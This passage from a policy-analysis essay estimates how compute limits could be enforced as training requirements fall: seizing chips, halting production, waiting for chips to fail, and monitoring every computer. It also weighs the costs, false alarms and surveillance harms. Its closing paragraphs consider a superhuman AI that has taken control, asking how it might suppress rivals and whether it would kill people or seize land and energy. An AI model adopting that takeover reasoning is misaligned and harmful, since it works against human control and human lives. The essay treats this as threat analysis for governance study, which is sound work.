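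To gain time at that last stage, the suppressor would have to collect gaming cards too. Leaving people only hardware a tenth as fast would gain 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 3.3 years if it doubles and 8.8 years if it grows 1.3-fold. A second tenfold cut would gain the same again. The first cut would mean taking the best cards from millions of households. The second would mean taking ordinary graphics cards, and then the graphics processors built into the main chips of most PCs, which a government can't collect without taking the whole computer.

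A law that covered only the dangerous cards would have to define them, which is hard. American export controls distinguish between data-centre and consumer chips. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advises keeping this distinction for now because nobody has proposed a technical definition precise enough to stop chip designers from exploiting it. It also recommends that officials track where consumer cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads. The draft treaty avoids the problem by covering hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and leaves the details to an annex.

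### Stopping production and waiting

Chip factories are much easier to find than chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The draft treaty allows monitored production to continue, possibly with a yearly cap. If monitoring fails, its authors would fall back on a ban on all new AI chips.

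A suppressor that stopped chip production would then have to wait for existing chips to wear out. If a tenth of them fail each year, the number of possible dangerous training runs shrinks only if algorithms improve by less than about 1.1-fold a year. To keep that number from growing, two thirds of the remaining chips would have to fail each year at threefold annual progress, half at twofold, and 23 percent at 1.3-fold.

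Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. If that meant a quarter of them failed each year, waiting for chips to fail would work, though very slowly, at 1.3-fold progress a year, but not at the faster rates. The real failure rate is probably lower, because companies often retire chips when better ones are available, and owners who could buy no replacements would run their old chips for longer and repair them. Waiting is therefore useful mainly to a suppressor that has already slowed research drastically.

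As the compute needed to train a dangerous system falls, a halt to chip production would have to cover more kinds of chips. Stopping production of AI chips would have limited side effects, because their large memory and specialised circuits make them easy to tell apart from the chips in phones. Stopping production of gaming cards would inconvenience many more people. Stopping production of every chip that could eventually train a dangerous system would halt production of ordinary computers, on which hospitals, banks and power grids depend.

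### Monitoring every computer

The remaining possibility is to let people keep their computers but control what they run on them. Weak forms of the basic technology already exist. Governments could require software updates that make AI chips report their location, but owners can decline an update, and a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust controls built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. They hope that adding these controls to chips already in monitored facilities would take another one or two years.

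These plans are for data centres, where inspectors have plenty of evidence to use. A large site draws as much electricity as a city, and its power lines and waste heat are visible from satellites. Training also requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can limit the speed of the cables. These methods don't work for a single gaming card, which uses about as much power during training as during a game.

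If governments can see a decade or two in advance that home computers will become dangerous, they might have time to develop something better. They could have manufacturers build machines that block large training runs without sending the owner's files to anyone. People would switch to these machines as their old computers wore out or became outdated, but this would be slow. If 20 percent of the old machines went out of use each year, 11 percent would be left after ten years, or more than 300 million of the roughly 3 billion PCs with graphics processors that will soon be in use. At twofold progress or slower, there might be time to finish the replacement before one graphics card was enough to train a dangerous AI. At tenfold progress, the 5.5 years available would hardly be enough to design the new machines and begin selling them.

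Monitoring on this scale would also produce false alarms. Suppose 5 million people own top gaming cards and 50 of them are trying to build something dangerous. If the monitoring software caught all 50 but also flagged one innocent owner in a thousand each year, it would flag about 5,000 innocent people, and 99 percent of its alarms would be wrong. Even if it flagged only one innocent owner in 100,000, half of its alarms would be wrong. These errors would matter less if an alarm led an official to ask for an explanation than if it led a program to disable the computer.

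### Watching people and harming them

The first four premises of the argument for ever wider suppression support only the claim that a suppressor must be able to stop ever more people. The argument is often taken to mean that ever more people must lose their computers, or worse, but these premises don't show that. A suppressor could watch many people and interfere with very few, or take everyone's hardware and watch hardly anyone.

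| Measure | People under watch | People who lose hardware or its use |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for ever smaller clusters | Owners of enough chips, eventually households | Violators |
| Destroying AI chips | Chip owners at first, then mainly factories | All owners of AI chips and users of AI services |
| Stopping production | Chip factories | Everyone who would have bought new chips |
| Monitoring all computers | Nearly everyone | Violators and people falsely accused |

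Being watched is also a harm, and under a cruel government it can lead to worse harms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of their treaty could help an authoritarian state, but reply that a company that controlled a superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That risk may justify inspectors in a few thousand data centres. They don't extend the argument to homes, where they consider monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

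Checking each of 3 billion computers for five minutes a day would take about 31 million human officials. Existing inspection systems are far smaller. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. The draft treaty allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, unless the council changes the number.

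AI could do most of this reading. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. If a model with 3 billion active weights read a 10,000-token record of each computer's activity every day, the total for 3 billion computers would be

2 × 3 × 10^9 × 10^4 × 3 × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

About 5,000 H100s could do this at 40 percent of full speed. That is roughly one four-thousandth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. The length of the record and the size of the model are guesses, but a system that needed a hundred times as much computing power would still use less than 3 percent of that capacity.

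So a rich government could also afford to read the records. It would have more difficulty getting a trustworthy record from every computer in every country, including those that refused to cooperate, and persuading its own citizens to accept the monitoring. A democratic government might be unable to do either. Even if the technology for universal monitoring were cheap, the coalition might still prefer to let its limits fail.

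A superhuman AI that had taken control would not need anyone's consent to limit computing. It might be able to install monitoring software on most of the world's computers without their owners' help, or run the factories and build controls into every new computer. Nobody knows how difficult this would be, but an AI able to overpower every government could probably do much of it. As it built more chips, enforcement would take a smaller share of its resources, and it could reduce that share further by tolerating rivals too weak to threaten it.

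If such an AI could watch every computer with a tiny part of its capacity, it could prevent rivals without killing the people who might build them. This weakens the case that falling compute requirements would lead it to kill people. If it didn't trust the monitoring, it could confiscate the computers, because people without chips or chip factories can't train a neural network whatever algorithms they know. It might still prefer killing people, either to end the need for vigilance or to take the land and energy they use. It could want the land and energy even if the compute needed for training never fell. Whether it would kill to end the need for vigilance depends on how it compares permanently using a little of its capacity with the risks of attacking billions of people, including some it might still need to run its power stations.
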